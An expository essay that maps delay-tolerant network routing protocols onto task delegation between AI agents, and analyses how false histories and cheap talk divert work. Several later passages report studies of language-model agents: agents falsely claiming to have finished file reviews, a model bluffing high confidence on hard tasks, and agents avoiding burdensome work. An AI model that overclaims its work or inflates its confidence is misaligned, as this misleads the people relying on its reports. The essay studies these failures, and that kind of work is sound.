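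In a second scenario, 50 devices moved at random within 1,500 by 300 metres. PRoPHET delivered about as many messages as Epidemic Routing or slightly more, again with fewer transmissions, although a record of past meetings should be of little use when movement is random. Lindgren and colleagues explain that two devices that met recently are probably still close together. Recent dealings can therefore be informative even without a lasting pattern behind them, but only for a short time.

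PRoPHET has also been used outside simulations. For a week in August 2006, a test network in the Swedish mountains used it to carry e-mail and web pages between four camps and an internet gateway through seven mobile relays. Larger and smaller deployments followed between 2007 and 2010. These deployments showed that the protocol can work on real equipment. The specification describes no rival protocol running alongside PRoPHET in the 2006 test, so we can learn little from it about how much the choice of carriers contributed.

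PRoPHET limits copies only indirectly. Moreira and Mendes point out that it can flood the network when a message starts at a device with a very low value for the destination, because almost every device it meets has a higher value and receives a copy. The weakness comes from comparing each device with the sender. Under the same rule, an agent that was very bad at visa questions would delegate them to almost any other agent.

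### Encounter-Based Routing

In *Encounter-based routing in DTNs*, Nelson, Bakht and Kravets (2009) proposed a protocol that uses a fixed number of message copies. It is designed for delay-tolerant networks (DTNs), where messages can wait a long time for a connection. Here, EBR refers to this protocol rather than the general approach of the same name.

Each device counts its meetings with all other devices during a fixed window of time. At the end of the window, it combines the count with its previous encounter value and starts counting again from zero:

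new encounter value = *α* × count + (1 − *α*) × old encounter value.

The constant *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest window. With *α* = 0.5, a device B that had a value of 10 and then met 20 others in the latest window would have a value of 15. If B then met no other devices for three windows, its value would halve each time and end at about 1.9. Because values decay this way, EBR needs no separate ageing rule.

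The sender decides at the start how many copies of a message there will be. When two devices meet, the one with the message divides its copies in proportion to their encounter values. If A holds *m* copies, it gives B

*m* × (B's value) / (A's value + B's value).

Say A has a value of 5, B has a value of 15, and A holds 12 copies. B gets 12 × 15/20 = 9 and A keeps 3. If A next meets C, whose value is 10, it gives C 3 × 10/15 = 2 and keeps 1. B divides its 9 copies in the same way when it meets another node. The network never holds more than 12 copies, whereas PRoPHET sets no such limit.

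EBR rates B only by how many devices it meets, whatever the destination, while PRoPHET estimates how likely B is to reach this particular clinic. Under EBR, a courier that spends all day in a crowded market at the other end of the valley would get most of A's copies and might never go near the clinic. But each device has to keep only one number about itself instead of one about every destination. A device with a high number also has many chances to pass copies on to devices that do go to the clinic.

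Nelson and colleagues report that EBR delivered up to 40% more messages than the best existing protocols and achieved up to 145% more goodput, roughly the number of messages delivered per transmission. If the first figure is a relative gain, EBR would deliver 70% of messages where another protocol delivered 50%. Both figures are best cases, so they don't show the typical gain. EBR also did better than the other protocols on three combined measures of performance that Nelson and colleagues introduced. Combined measures make sense here because a protocol can deliver more messages by flooding the network with copies, but a protocol's designers are not neutral judges of how to weight the parts.

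Both protocols rely on what the other device reports. A did not observe B's visits to the clinic or count B's meetings, so a device that reports false values can attract messages it will never deliver.

### From carriers to delegates

Most parts of the two protocols have a counterpart in the delegation of tasks:

| Routing | Delegation |
|---|---|
| message | task |
| carrier | delegate |
| copies of a message | duplicate assignments of a task |
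| record of meetings | interaction history |
| delivery predictability for one destination | estimated reliability at one kind of task |
| encounter value | total number of recent dealings, of any kind |
| ageing | giving old dealings less weight |
| transitivity | using what one peer reports about another |

Choosing between PRoPHET's values and EBR's is therefore the same as A's choice between counting only B's visa questions and counting its translations too.

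Transitivity corresponds to asking X about D. PRoPHET discounts X's report by *P*(A, X), which measures how often A and X meet. This makes sense for carriers, because A can only send a message through X if they meet again. But *P*(A, X) doesn't measure whether X's past reports were accurate, so a delegator would need a different discount.

Duplicating a task can cause more problems than duplicating a message. An extra copy of a message uses some storage and a transmission, but an extra assignment of a task may use as many resources as the first. In Epidemic Routing, every message also has a unique identifier, so a device can recognise one it has already seen. But two agents that answer the same visa question may give different answers, and A then has to work out which is right. Some tasks also have an effect each time they are completed, so if two agents book the same flight, A ends up with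 two tickets. EBR's division into 9 and 3 therefore applies best to a large batch of small, separate tasks, which A can divide among its peers without duplicating work.

Delivery is also much easier to recognise than good work, because a message has either reached the clinic or not. Many tasks have no such clear test of success. In the 2012 version of PRoPHET, the network spreads an acknowledgement after delivery so that devices still carrying the message can delete it, but the acknowledgement does not raise any device's delivery predictability. Carriers raise that value by meeting destinations, so a carrier that lost every message it accepted would still keep a high value as long as it kept visiting the clinic.

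In a network of cooperative devices, this gap is small. A carrier that comes within range of the clinic hands over the message automatically, so meeting the destination is nearly all it has to do. With tasks, the number of dealings an agent has had may be unrelated to how good its results are, even if every record is true. Suppose that in the past month D did 75 tasks and succeeded in 30, while B did 25 and succeeded in 20. If A divides twelve new tasks in proportion to the number of dealings, D gets nine and B gets three. A can then expect six successes and a total gain of zero. It could expect to gain 36 by doing all twelve tasks itself and 72 by giving them all to B.

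Counting successes instead of dealings does not fix this, because D still has 30 successes and B has 20. Failures have to count against an agent, as in the (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula. Neither PRoPHET nor EBR records failures. Their values fall only when encounters are absent, through ageing or an empty window.

PRoPHET also lets A keep its own copy of a message, so A loses little by giving another to a mediocre carrier, and a carrier only has to be better than A to qualify. But if A hands over a task with a deadline and waits for the result, it usually gives up the chance to do the work itself. The delegate then has to clear the threshold of 0.65, not just be better than some other peer. PRoPHET's comparison does suit delegation quite well when A asks B only to pass a question on to someone who can answer it, because B's job is then to know and meet the right agents.

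### When past meetings stop predicting future ones

All methods of this kind need some regularity. Moreira and Mendes state the assumption that the average time between two devices' past meetings should be close to the average in the future. The 2012 specification likewise requires conditions to stay similar over enough meetings for devices to form accurate values.

Even when meetings follow a stable pattern, their average rate can leave out useful information about timing. Suppose B passes the clinic at nine every morning and C passes it at five every afternoon. Their long-run meeting rates are the same, but only C can carry a message that is written at four in the afternoon and must arrive by midnight. *A Little Prediction Goes a Long Way* (Roy, Sridharan and colleagues, 2013) describes REAPER, a protocol that keeps this information by dividing a repeating period, such as a day, into short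 slots and recording the slots in which two devices met.

Suppose that over four days B met the clinic once between eight and nine, twice between nine and ten, and once between ten and eleven, giving shares of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. REAPER adds these in order and reaches 1 at the end of the third slot, so it predicts a meeting by eleven. It then looks for the path with the fewest hand-overs that still meets the message's deadline.

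In simulations by Roy and colleagues, where human and vehicle movements repeated with limited variation, REAPER's throughput was 9% to 200% higher than that of a version of PRoPHET modified to pass on a single copy. Some of the gain may have come from REAPER also taking path length into account. Still, A's records could have the same kind of gap. A peer that succeeds in eight tasks out of ten might be nearly perfect at night and poor during the day, when its owner's other customers keep it busy.

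An emergency removes the regularity altogether. *Delay-Tolerant Networking for Tsunami Evacuation on the Small Island of Hachijojima* (Kawano and Radenkovic, 2026) simulates the half hour between a tsunami warning and the first wave on a Japanese island of about 7,000 people. The simulation moved 1,500 pedestrians, 750 cars and ten emergency vehicles over the island's real road map, and every message was for one of eight shelters. Most devices had a radio range of 30 metres. Unlike in the 2004 simulations, the devices had no time to build up a history before the first messages.

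In five runs per protocol, with about 37 messages in each run, PRoPHET delivered an average of 8.6% of the messages (roughly 16 in total) and Epidemic Routing delivered 33% (roughly 61). The samples are small, but Epidemic Routing's worst run delivered ten messages, compared with five in PRoPHET's best run. Delivered messages took about 10 minutes to arrive with PRoPHET and 15 with Epidemic Routing. This comparison is biased toward PRoPHET because it counts only delivered messages, and Epidemic Routing might have delivered, late, many of the messages that PRoPHET never delivered.

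Kawano and Radenkovic attribute the result to contact histories not having had time to settle. The protocol's rules make this plausible. At the start, every device's value for every shelter is zero. Two devices that meet at that point have equal values, so neither hands over its messages until a device has passed a shelter or met another device that has. A greedy delegator is in a similar position when all its peers are newcomers.

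But the devices did not stay in this state for long. The reported figures imply that PRoPHET made about 4,300 transmissions per run, well over a hundred for each message, compared with about 54,000 for Epidemic Routing. It delivered about a quarter as many messages as Epidemic Routing with about a twelfth as many transmissions. This doesn't show that the thin records were useful, since the later copies in a flood add less than the first ones. The study did not include a protocol that passed the same number of copies to carriers at random, which would be needed to test whether the records helped.

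PRoPHET never had to drop a message, so storage was not what limited it, and it was saving space it did not need. Epidemic Routing dropped between 11,000 and 34,000 copies per run. Kawano and Radenkovic acknowledge that the settings may also have been wrong for such a short period, because they kept the simulator's defaults. The simulated people moved between random points on the roads instead of heading for the shelters, so the study does not test what happens when everyone flees in the same direction and rarely meets the same person twice. In an earlier trial with a range of 15 metres, neither protocol delivered anything, and no way of choosing carriers could have helped.

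Kawano and Radenkovic recommend something close to flooding for the first half hour to an hour, with a limit on copies and priority for messages to shelters. A delegator in a new market, where nobody has a useful record yet, could likewise spread its work over several peers instead of waiting for one to stand out. It would have to pay each of them and would need a way to tell which results were good.

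## How false histories divert tasks

Suppose A accepts D's claim of 40 successes in 40 tasks as if it had observed them itself. A then estimates D's success rate at 41/42 = 0.976, compared with 0.80 for C and 0.75 for B, so A gives D the task, expecting to gain 9.5. Because D's true success rate is 0.4, A loses 2 on average. It would have gained an average of 6 with B or 4 with C.

Each task that A gives D adds a first-hand result, so A will eventually find out. If A adds these results to the forty reported successes, and D succeeds at its true rate, A's estimate for D stays above its estimate for C until D has done 19 tasks. By then A is 152 worse off than if it had used B. If D had claimed 1,000 successes, it would have kept getting the work for about 500 tasks.

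### What a misreport can change

An agent can misreport its own record or another agent's by adding dealings that never happened, leaving out some that did, or changing their results. Suppose X has given B ten tasks of its own, and B succeeded in eight. The table shows A's estimates when it gives reports full weight. In the rows about B, A adds X's report to its own record of 8 successes in 10 tasks.

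| Misreport | True record | Reported record | Estimate from true record | Estimate from report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D invents 40 successes | none | 40 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| D leaves out 60 failures | 40 of 100 | 40 of 40 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| D reports 24 failures as successes | 16 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| X invents 10 failures by B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| X leaves out B's 8 successes | 8 of 10 | 0 of 2 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
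| X reports B's 8 successes as failures | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

All three false reports about B push it below A's threshold of 0.65, even though A has seen B succeed eight times. False reports do more harm to a peer with a shorter first-hand record. If X had no real dealings to report and invented two failures for each peer, B would fall from 0.75 to 0.64 and C from 0.80 to 0.57.

In some routing protocols, a false report about another device can reach most of the network. Choo, Chan and Chang (2010), in *Robustness of DTN against Routing Attacks*, studied this in MaxProp, where each device keeps a dated table of its own contacts. Devices pass on copies of one another's tables and keep the version with the latest date. If the tables are unsigned, an attacker can issue a false one in a victim's name with a later date than the real one.

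Suppose *N* attackers keep doing this while the victim keeps issuing the correct table. If devices meet at random, a carrier's version is equally likely to have come from any of the attackers or from the victim, so on average *N*/(*N* + 1) of the carriers hold a false table. One attacker misleads half of them and two mislead two thirds, however large the network is.

### Winning, avoiding and intercepting work

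D exaggerates its record to win work, but an agent may also misreport its record to avoid work. *An Evaluation of Routing Reliability in Non-Collaborative Opportunistic Networks* (Chen, Chiou and Chen, 2009) describes how a "free rider" does this in PRoPHET. It relies on other devices to carry its messages but avoids carrying theirs by claiming that it has never met the destination and reporting a delivery predictability of 0.

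A "black hole", by contrast, reports a value close to 1, accepts the message and drops it. Chen and colleagues point out that a device may also lose messages by accident, because it has a weak battery or too little storage. A deliberate attacker can also keep whatever it receives. For an agent that intercepts a visa question, the traveller's passport details might be worth more than the fee.

These motives lead to different losses for A. If B plays down its record to avoid a task, A gives the task to C and earns 4 on average instead of 6. If D exaggerates to win the task and then does its best, A loses 2. If D never intends to do the task, A loses 10 every time, which is 16 worse than using B.

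### Why giving reports less weight is not enough

A could give reports less weight than first-hand results. At 5% weight, D's forty reported successes count as two, and its estimate is 3/4 = 0.75. This equals B's estimate and is below C's, so D no longer gets the task.

But D can claim any number it likes. If it claims 1,000 successes, they count as fifty, and its estimate is back up to 51/52 = 0.98. In general, when A gives reported successes a weight *w*, a claim of *n* successes gives an estimate of

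(*wn* + 1) / (*wn* + 2).

This exceeds C's 0.80 when *wn* is more than 3, so D needs to claim more than 60 successes at 5% weight, or more than 300 at 1%. At a lower weight, D can simply claim a larger number with no extra effort. An agent that truthfully reports forty successes stays at 0.75, so the discount favours the agents that exaggerate most.

A cap avoids this problem by limiting how much all of D's reported successes can count together. If the cap is one task, D's estimate can't exceed 2/3 = 0.67, however many successes it claims. The cap has to apply to reports of failure too. If X's invented failures count as at most one task for each peer, B's estimate falls only to 0.69 and C's to 0.67, so A still picks B.

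A cap of one task would not stop A from delegating to D if B and C were busy, because 0.67 is above 0.65. To prevent that, A would have to count D's reports as less than 0.86 of a task. An honest newcomer with a 95% success rate could not then get its first task based on its reports. The cap also works only if A can tell which reports come from the same source, which is hard when one owner can run many fake identities.

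### False values in encounter-based routing

In EBR, each device reports its own encounter value, which determines its share of the copies. Suppose A and D both have a true value of 5 and A holds twelve copies. D gets six if it is honest, but if it claims 95, its share is 12 × 95/100 = 11.4, so A gives it eleven and keeps one. When A later meets B, whose value is 15, A has no spare copies. D has little reason to claim more than 95, since a value of 995 would only raise its share to 11.9.

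In PRoPHET, A loses less directly because it keeps its copy, but D's false value also enters A's own estimate through the transitivity rule. Suppose A again has a value of 0.10 for the clinic and meets D for the first time. D has never been near the clinic but reports a value of 1. Under the original rules, A gives D a copy and updates its own value:

*P*(A, clinic) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.27.

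A then meets C, whose honest value for the clinic is 0.20. Before meeting D, A would have given C a copy. Now A has the higher value, so C gets nothing from A and gives A copies of its own messages for the clinic. The two devices also update their values when they meet, but A's remains higher. A has reported nothing that it knew to be false, yet it diverts messages from a better carrier and will give D copies if they meet again.

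The 2012 revision of PRoPHET makes this single false claim more damaging. A's value becomes 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45 instead of 0.27. With the recommended ageing factors, the value takes about 1,500 time units to fall back to 0.10, compared with about 49 under the original rules. Lindgren's 2012 specification of PRoPHET lists the black-hole attack first among attacks on the protocol.

An attacker can also target one destination. Li, Wu and Srinivasan (2009), in *Thwarting Blackhole Attacks in Distruption-Tolerant Networks using Encounter Tickets*, describe how the attacker would report the highest possible value for that destination, collect the messages addressed to it and forge an acknowledgement for each. Other devices would then delete their copies, as they do after a real delivery, so the attacker can destroy copies it never received.

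A false report that a task is finished has a similar effect in delegation, because the delegator stops looking for someone else to do it. Language-model agents produce such reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to review large collections of files and write a one-page brief. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left 128 reviews incomplete, and in 87 of them they explicitly claimed to have done more than they had.

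### How much damage black holes did in simulations

Chen and colleagues simulated three protocols using records of real contacts between devices. One set of records covered three days at a conference and the other eleven weeks on a university campus, with about 270 devices in each. They ran 200 simulations for every setup and varied the share of uncooperative devices.

On the campus records, PRoPHET delivered more messages than Epidemic Routing when the uncooperative devices were free riders. When they were black holes, PRoPHET delivered the fewest messages of the three protocols, both on campus and at the conference. Free riders and black holes are equally useless as carriers, but PRoPHET selects black holes over other carriers because of the values they report, whereas devices running the other two protocols use carriers in the order they meet them.

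Li and colleagues tested forged histories more directly. They simulated a network of 33 devices using the recorded movements of buses in Massachusetts. Up to five of the devices were black holes, and each added 100 false encounters, with random partners and times, to its history. They compared MaxProp with a protocol that chose carriers at random and with their own method, which predicts future encounters from the times of past ones.

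When nobody checked their histories, the attackers attracted most of the messages from the devices they met. With three attackers, MaxProp delivered significantly more messages once devices had to prove each claimed encounter with an "encounter ticket" signed by both parties. The false encounters made no difference to random choice, which ignores histories. But random choice also gives up the useful information in histories, and with tickets in use it delivered significantly fewer messages than the other two methods.

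Earlier experiments had suggested that attackers who only drop messages do little harm to MaxProp. Choo and colleagues explain that other copies usually reach the destination by paths that avoid the attackers. Li and colleagues' results may differ partly because they normally let a device replicate each message only three times, so losing a copy mattered more. A delegator usually gives each task to one agent, so it has no other copies to fall back on.

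Choo and colleagues then designed a stronger attack. The attackers flooded the network with messages to a device that did not exist, and falsified other devices' tables so that these messages got priority. They also impersonated real destinations and forged acknowledgements. Two attackers were enough to cut deliveries by 30% to 50% in two networks, one of 41 devices at a conference and one of about 19 buses on a typical day. We can't tell from the experiment how much of this damage came from the false tables alone, and the attack works only if nobody checks identities.

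### When trusting claims is worse than choosing at random

In these simulations, the attackers drop everything they receive. Agents that exaggerate to win work may still do it, but less well than others would. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, tested whether such exaggeration could make relying on agents' claims worse for a delegator than ignoring them.

The simulation had ten delegates with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three added 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest claims in the pool. The quality of each result was the delegate's true quality plus some random noise. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three rules:

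| How the delegator chose | Mean quality | Tasks given to exaggerating delegates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest claimed quality | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest "attested" quality | 0.95 | 0% |

Prakash calls the second result the provenance paradox, since information that should have helped the delegator led it to choose worse than chance.

A delegator that always picks the delegate with the highest claim gets, on average, that delegate's true quality, while one that picks at random gets the average quality of the pool. Following claims is therefore worse than random choice exactly when the top claimant's true quality is below the pool average. If several delegates tie for the highest claim, the same condition applies to their average true quality.

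To rank first, a below-average delegate has to exaggerate by more than the gap between the highest honest claim and the pool's average. In Prakash's simulation, that gap was roughly 0.95 − 0.68 = 0.27, and all three exaggerating delegates added more than that. If they had added only 0.15, one could have overtaken the best honest delegate only if its true quality was at least about 0.80. The delegator would then have missed the best delegate but still done better than choosing at random.

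The same condition applies to A. If D claims the most, A does worse by following claims than by choosing at random whenever D's success rate is below 0.75, the average of B's and C's. At D's true rate of 0.4, A loses 2 per task by following claims. It would earn an average of 2.67 by choosing at random and 3 by keeping the work.

Prakash also varied the share of dishonest delegates from 10% to 70%, the amount of exaggeration and the size of the pool. Following claims was worse than random choice in 10 of the 36 combinations. Most of these had at least 30% dishonest delegates and medium or high exaggeration (0.25 or more). The paradox did not emerge in most combinations, although Prakash writes in the abstract that it emerges reliably when dishonest delegates are present.

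In the attested condition, the simulation gave the delegator each delegate's true quality, so the delegator always chose the best one and got 0.95 by construction. This result is an upper limit on what any system of checks could achieve, and it doesn't show whether attestation works. A real system would make mistakes, and Prakash acknowledges that the paper provides no infrastructure for attesting quality.

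### Tests with real models

Prakash repeated the comparison with three versions of Anthropic's Claude models. The best was Claude Sonnet, followed by the smaller Claude Haiku. The third was Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences, and Prakash assigned this version the highest claimed quality. Sonnet graded the answers to ten reasoning tasks on a scale from 1 to 10.

Choosing delegates by their claims always selected the short-answer version and scored 8.90 on average, compared with 9.30 for random choice. This is weak evidence, because the difference is four points in total over ten tasks and the grader was also one of the competitors. Always using Sonnet also scored 9.30, so the test couldn't distinguish the supposed best delegate from a random mixture that included the worst. Prakash wrote the false claim into the setup, so the test doesn't show whether a model would have made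 it unprompted.

In a larger experiment from *EAIR*, a study of risks when agents work together in companies (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), an orchestrating agent chose who should review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. A legal reviewer, a commercial reviewer and a generalist each submitted a bid rating its own abilities. Only the legal reviewer could look up the company policies needed to spot the contract's most important defect, a clause about where the supplier could store data. The same model played all the roles in a run, and the researchers tested ten models under eight sets of conditions.

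The orchestrator passed over the legal reviewer in 149 of 240 runs, or 62%. The rate ranged from 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% for Mistral Large 3. In the experiment's scoring, the legal reviewer fully or partly caught the defect in 84% of its reviews, compared with 35% for the generalist, which got most of the work.

Reviewers exaggerating their abilities does not explain most of these errors. Ma and colleagues also had each reviewer examine the contract alone, which let them compare its performance with its bids. The generalist's ratings were accurate on average, while the commercial reviewer exaggerated the most and got only about 5% of the work. Unlike the delegator in Prakash's simulation, these orchestrators were not simply picking the highest claim.

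Other information in the setup favoured the generalist. The orchestrator usually had a 12-hour deadline, while the legal reviewer's instructions encouraged it to hedge and quote a realistic estimate of several days. The orchestrator also knew that the generalist had produced twelve well-reviewed contract summaries, which were not legal reviews. Removing the deadline pressure improved the combined results for choosing the right reviewer and catching the defect more than any other change the researchers tested.

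Most of the bad choices did not lead to a bad contract being approved without warning. In many runs, the summary sent to the approving agent still included some mention of risk, and in others that agent stopped the contract anyway. Only 6 of the 240 runs failed at every stage. But the approving agent learned who had done the review in only 9 runs, so it could rarely tell that the orchestrator had sent the contract to the wrong reviewer.

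## When peers have reason to report truthfully

D wins tasks with its false record and loses nothing by lying. Another agent might lose by lying, or gain nothing, and A could then believe its report without checking. A may know enough about an agent's incentives to judge whether it has a reason to lie, even when A knows nothing about the agent's history.

### One task that every agent wants

Suppose A has one task and has never dealt with any of the candidates. Good agents succeed at such tasks 80% of the time and poor ones 40%. A asks an agent which kind it is. Assume that:

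1. the agent earns the same fee for getting the task whether it succeeds or fails;
2. it can make any claim at no cost;
3. A cannot check the claim before delegating;
4. neither A nor anyone A talks to will ever deal with the agent again.

Premises 1 and 4 mean that an agent, good or poor, cares only about its chance of getting the task. Premises 2 and 3 mean that nothing stops it from making whichever claim gives it the best chance. If calling itself good helped, every agent would do so. All the claims that agents actually make must therefore lead to the same chance, so A cannot base its decision on them and can only base it on the average agent.

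If half the agents are good, the average success rate is 0.60, which is below A's threshold of 0.65, so A keeps the task and earns 3. If agents told the truth, A would delegate to the good ones and earn 4.5 on average. Without truthful reports, good agents lose too, because they get no work. If more than 62.5% of agents were good, A would delegate to any agent that asked, including the poor ones.

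Economists call costless claims of this kind "cheap talk", and an outcome in which the claims carry no information "babbling". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap talk*, observe that people typically say what they want others to believe, even when the incentives give listeners no reason to believe it. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite an incentive to lie. If some agents do the same, a claim can still be useful to A.

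### When the agent does not simply want the work

Premise 1 fails if an agent only wants tasks that it will do well. Suppose an agent gains 2 from a success and loses 3 from a failure, perhaps because it pays for computing time and earns its fee only on success. It wants the task only if its chance of success is above 0.6. An unreliable agent therefore has no reason to call itself good, so A can believe an agent that does. The agent's interests still differ slightly from A's, since an agent with a success rate of 0.62 would want a task that A would be better off keeping.

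Farrell and Rabin use the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco, an employer that can offer her a demanding job or an undemanding one. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she can simply tell Rayco the truth. If she wants the demanding job either way, Rayco learns nothing from what she says. Interests can also partly overlap. In *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, Horton, Johari and Kircher (2024) model employers that announce how much they are willing to pay for higher ability. Job-seekers use these messages to decide where to apply and what wage to ask for, so an employer that exaggerates can expect higher wage demands. Under certain conditions, the messages are informative even though they cost nothing to send.

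*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) summarises Crawford and Sobel's classic model, in which messages become less informative as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until they convey no information at all ("babbling"). Even shared interests do not guarantee useful claims. If A ignores everything agents tell it, the agents have no reason to make their messages informative, and A is then right to ignore them.

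If the task is a burden, the incentive reverses, and good agents may claim to be poor ones, as free riders do in PRoPHET. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a related problem by giving three language-model agents five rounds to divide three compulsory steps of a project. When two of the steps paid very little for the time they took, all three runs failed because the agents left work unclaimed, apparently hoping another agent would take it. The agents avoided the work openly, so this is evidence of a motive to avoid burdensome tasks, but not of false reports.

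A therefore needs to know whether a peer wants the task. If D wants work but admits that it is bad at visa questions, A has good reason to believe it. The same admission is weak evidence if D is trying to avoid work.

Whether a peer has reason to report truthfully about another agent depends on what it gains from the delegating agent's choice. If it gains nothing, it has no reason to lie about a candidate, though it also has no reason to take much care. But if it wants to keep that candidate free for its own tasks, it gains by sending the delegating agent to a different one.

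### When a lie costs future work

Premise 4 fails when A and D expect to deal with each other again. Suppose half of A's tasks suit D. D always succeeds at those tasks and succeeds at the others 40% of the time. D reports whether each task suits it and earns one fee for each task A delegates to it. If D fails once, A never uses it again.

Let *γ*, the discount factor, be the value to D of a fee in the next round relative to the same fee now. It is below 1 if D prefers to be paid sooner or if the relationship might end. If a share *θ* of tasks suit D, an honest D earns *θ* fees per round on average, and its future work is worth *γθ*/(1 − *γ*) fees today. By lying about an unsuitable task, D gains one fee but loses that future work with probability *q*, the chance that A catches it. Lying does not pay when

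*q* × *γθ* / (1 − *γ*) ≥ 1.

Here *q* is 0.6 and *θ* is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lie costs D an average of 2.7 fees in future work, so D is better off telling the truth. With a factor of 0.7, the cost is 0.7 fees, so D lies. The break-even point is about 0.77. Even with a factor of 0.9, D would lie to get a larger task that paid three fees instead of one. Audits can help by raising *q*.

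In practice, honest agents fail too. If D failed at 10% of suitable tasks, A would eventually drop it even if it never lied. D's future work would then be worth less, so D would lose about 1.9 fees by lying instead of 2.7. If A forgave failures more readily, honest agents would keep their work for longer, but agents that lied would also lose less.

Economists have proved many results of this kind, known as folk theorems. According to *Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (Vilaça and Rodrigues, 2016), these theorems require that agents gain more from cooperating than they give up, that they have enough information to detect misbehaviour promptly, and that they do not know when their dealings will end. If D knows which round is the last, it will lie in that round because no later dealings depend on its honesty. Since it will lie then whatever it does earlier, it has no reason to be honest in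 the round before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

If A is unlikely to meet D again, other agents have to punish D for wronging A. Vilaça and Rodrigues show that this needs "timely punishments". A must be able to warn a third agent that will later deal with D and can refuse its request. If D works only with agents that A's messages never reach, it loses nothing. Some file-sharing networks have this problem because users mostly deal with others who share their interests.

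When agents gain much more from exchanges than they give up, timely punishments are enough to sustain them. In general, the punishers also need enough information to coordinate, so that one offence does not lead to too many punishments. These results apply to agents that exchange messages directly and can each see whether the other has done its part. An agent that receives a false work history cannot see that it is false, so punishment is harder to arrange.

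### The Confidence Game

D told the truth in the last example because A would drop it after a failure. Arghal and colleagues examine what happens when the party that delegates has to decide, from the evidence, whether a failure should cost the agent its trust. In their model, an AI agent reports its confidence to a human user over two rounds. In each round, the user can do the task herself, which takes effort *e* and always succeeds, or pay the agent a fee *c*. Success is worth *r*. She should delegate if the chance of success is above

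1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

With *r* = 20, *c* = 10 and *e* = 17, the user has the same payoffs as A and the same threshold of 0.65.

Each task is easy or hard for the agent, and more tasks are easy for more able agents. The agent knows its chance of success, say 0.8 for an easy task and 0.4 for a hard one, and reports it as high or low. Honest agents report truthfully, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most fees. The user does not know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees whether a task succeeds only if she delegates it.

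In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect. If the user delegates only after high reports, it reports high every time. High reports then come from all easy tasks and from the hard tasks of strategic agents. The "trust index" is the ratio between these two groups. For a high report to be worth acting on, the index must be at least

(0.65 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.65) = 1.67.

If half the tasks are easy, the user never delegates when fewer than 40% of agents are honest (the region of distrust). Above that level, she delegates after a high report (the region of conditional trust). In part of this second region, the agent's reputation for ability is so strong that she may delegate whatever it reports (blind trust).

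Complete honesty also fails in the first round. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so a strategic agent could "bluff" by reporting high on a hard task without damaging its reputation. How often it bluffs depends on how secure its reputation is. The table applies when the user starts with conditional trust and delegates only after high reports.

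| Reputation | When all strategic agents bluff, the user still trusts the agent after | How often a strategic agent bluffs on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | success or failure | always |
| Fragile | success only | always if it cares enough about the present fee, otherwise sometimes |
| Exposed | neither | always if the present fee matters more than the next, otherwise sometimes |

When its reputation is fragile, the agent, like D, weighs the present fee against a 60% chance of failing and losing the next one. It always bluffs if it values the present fee at more than 0.6 times the next. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, but it cannot stop altogether, because the user would then go back to forgiving failures.

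Strategic agents bluff more often when A is more trusting. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for every agent, and strategic agents are patient. If A believes that 60% of agents are honest, the strategic ones bluff on about 42% of their hard tasks. At 70% they bluff on 83%, and above about 73% they always bluff. When A is more trusting, it is more willing to blame a failure on bad luck, so a strategic agent risks less by lying.

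The model also allows under-reporting, in which a strategic agent reports low on an easy task. This benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make high reports a better sign, because they report all their easy tasks as high. To offset this, strategic agents must report hard tasks as high more often than easy ones, by a margin of at least *h*/(1 − *h*), where *h* is the share of honest agents. The margin cannot exceed 1, so under-reporting requires honest agents to be a minority. In such a market, A could not assume that a low report was honest.

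Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and agent patience, the model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. It bluffed about 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicted constant bluffing. The model seems to have underestimated the user's trust, since in cases where she would always accept a high report, it put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average.

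On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model had to judge its own chances of being right. When the researchers simply asked for its confidence, the average was 10 percentage points above its accuracy. In the game, the gap grew to 19 points. The game also halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, so the reports were less useful even to someone who expected exaggeration. Using the reporting rates from the first experiment, Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew how the agent lied, she would recover less than a third of that loss.

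Very little in the theory requires the user to be human, and in the experiments the user was a program that updated its beliefs exactly. If A delegates to another agent that earns a fee regardless of the result, the last-round argument and the trade-off between present and future fees still apply. But A can choose among several peers and hear about them from X. It can also try a peer to learn about it, which the model's user never does. D might also escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. Most importantly, the model's agent reports its chances of success on the coming task, whereas D reports its past. D's report is already true or false when D makes it, so A might find evidence against it without delegating anything.

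### Tit-for-tat among message carriers

Carrying other devices' messages is a burden, so a device's owner may prefer that it carry only its own. *Incentive-Aware Routing in DTNs* (Shevade, Song and colleagues, 2008) simulated networks made up entirely of such selfish devices. Without incentives, a message arrived only if its sender met the destination directly. Deliveries fell to 20% of the full-cooperation level in an artificial network, 70% in a network based on recorded contacts at a conference, and 60% in one based on the movements of zebras.

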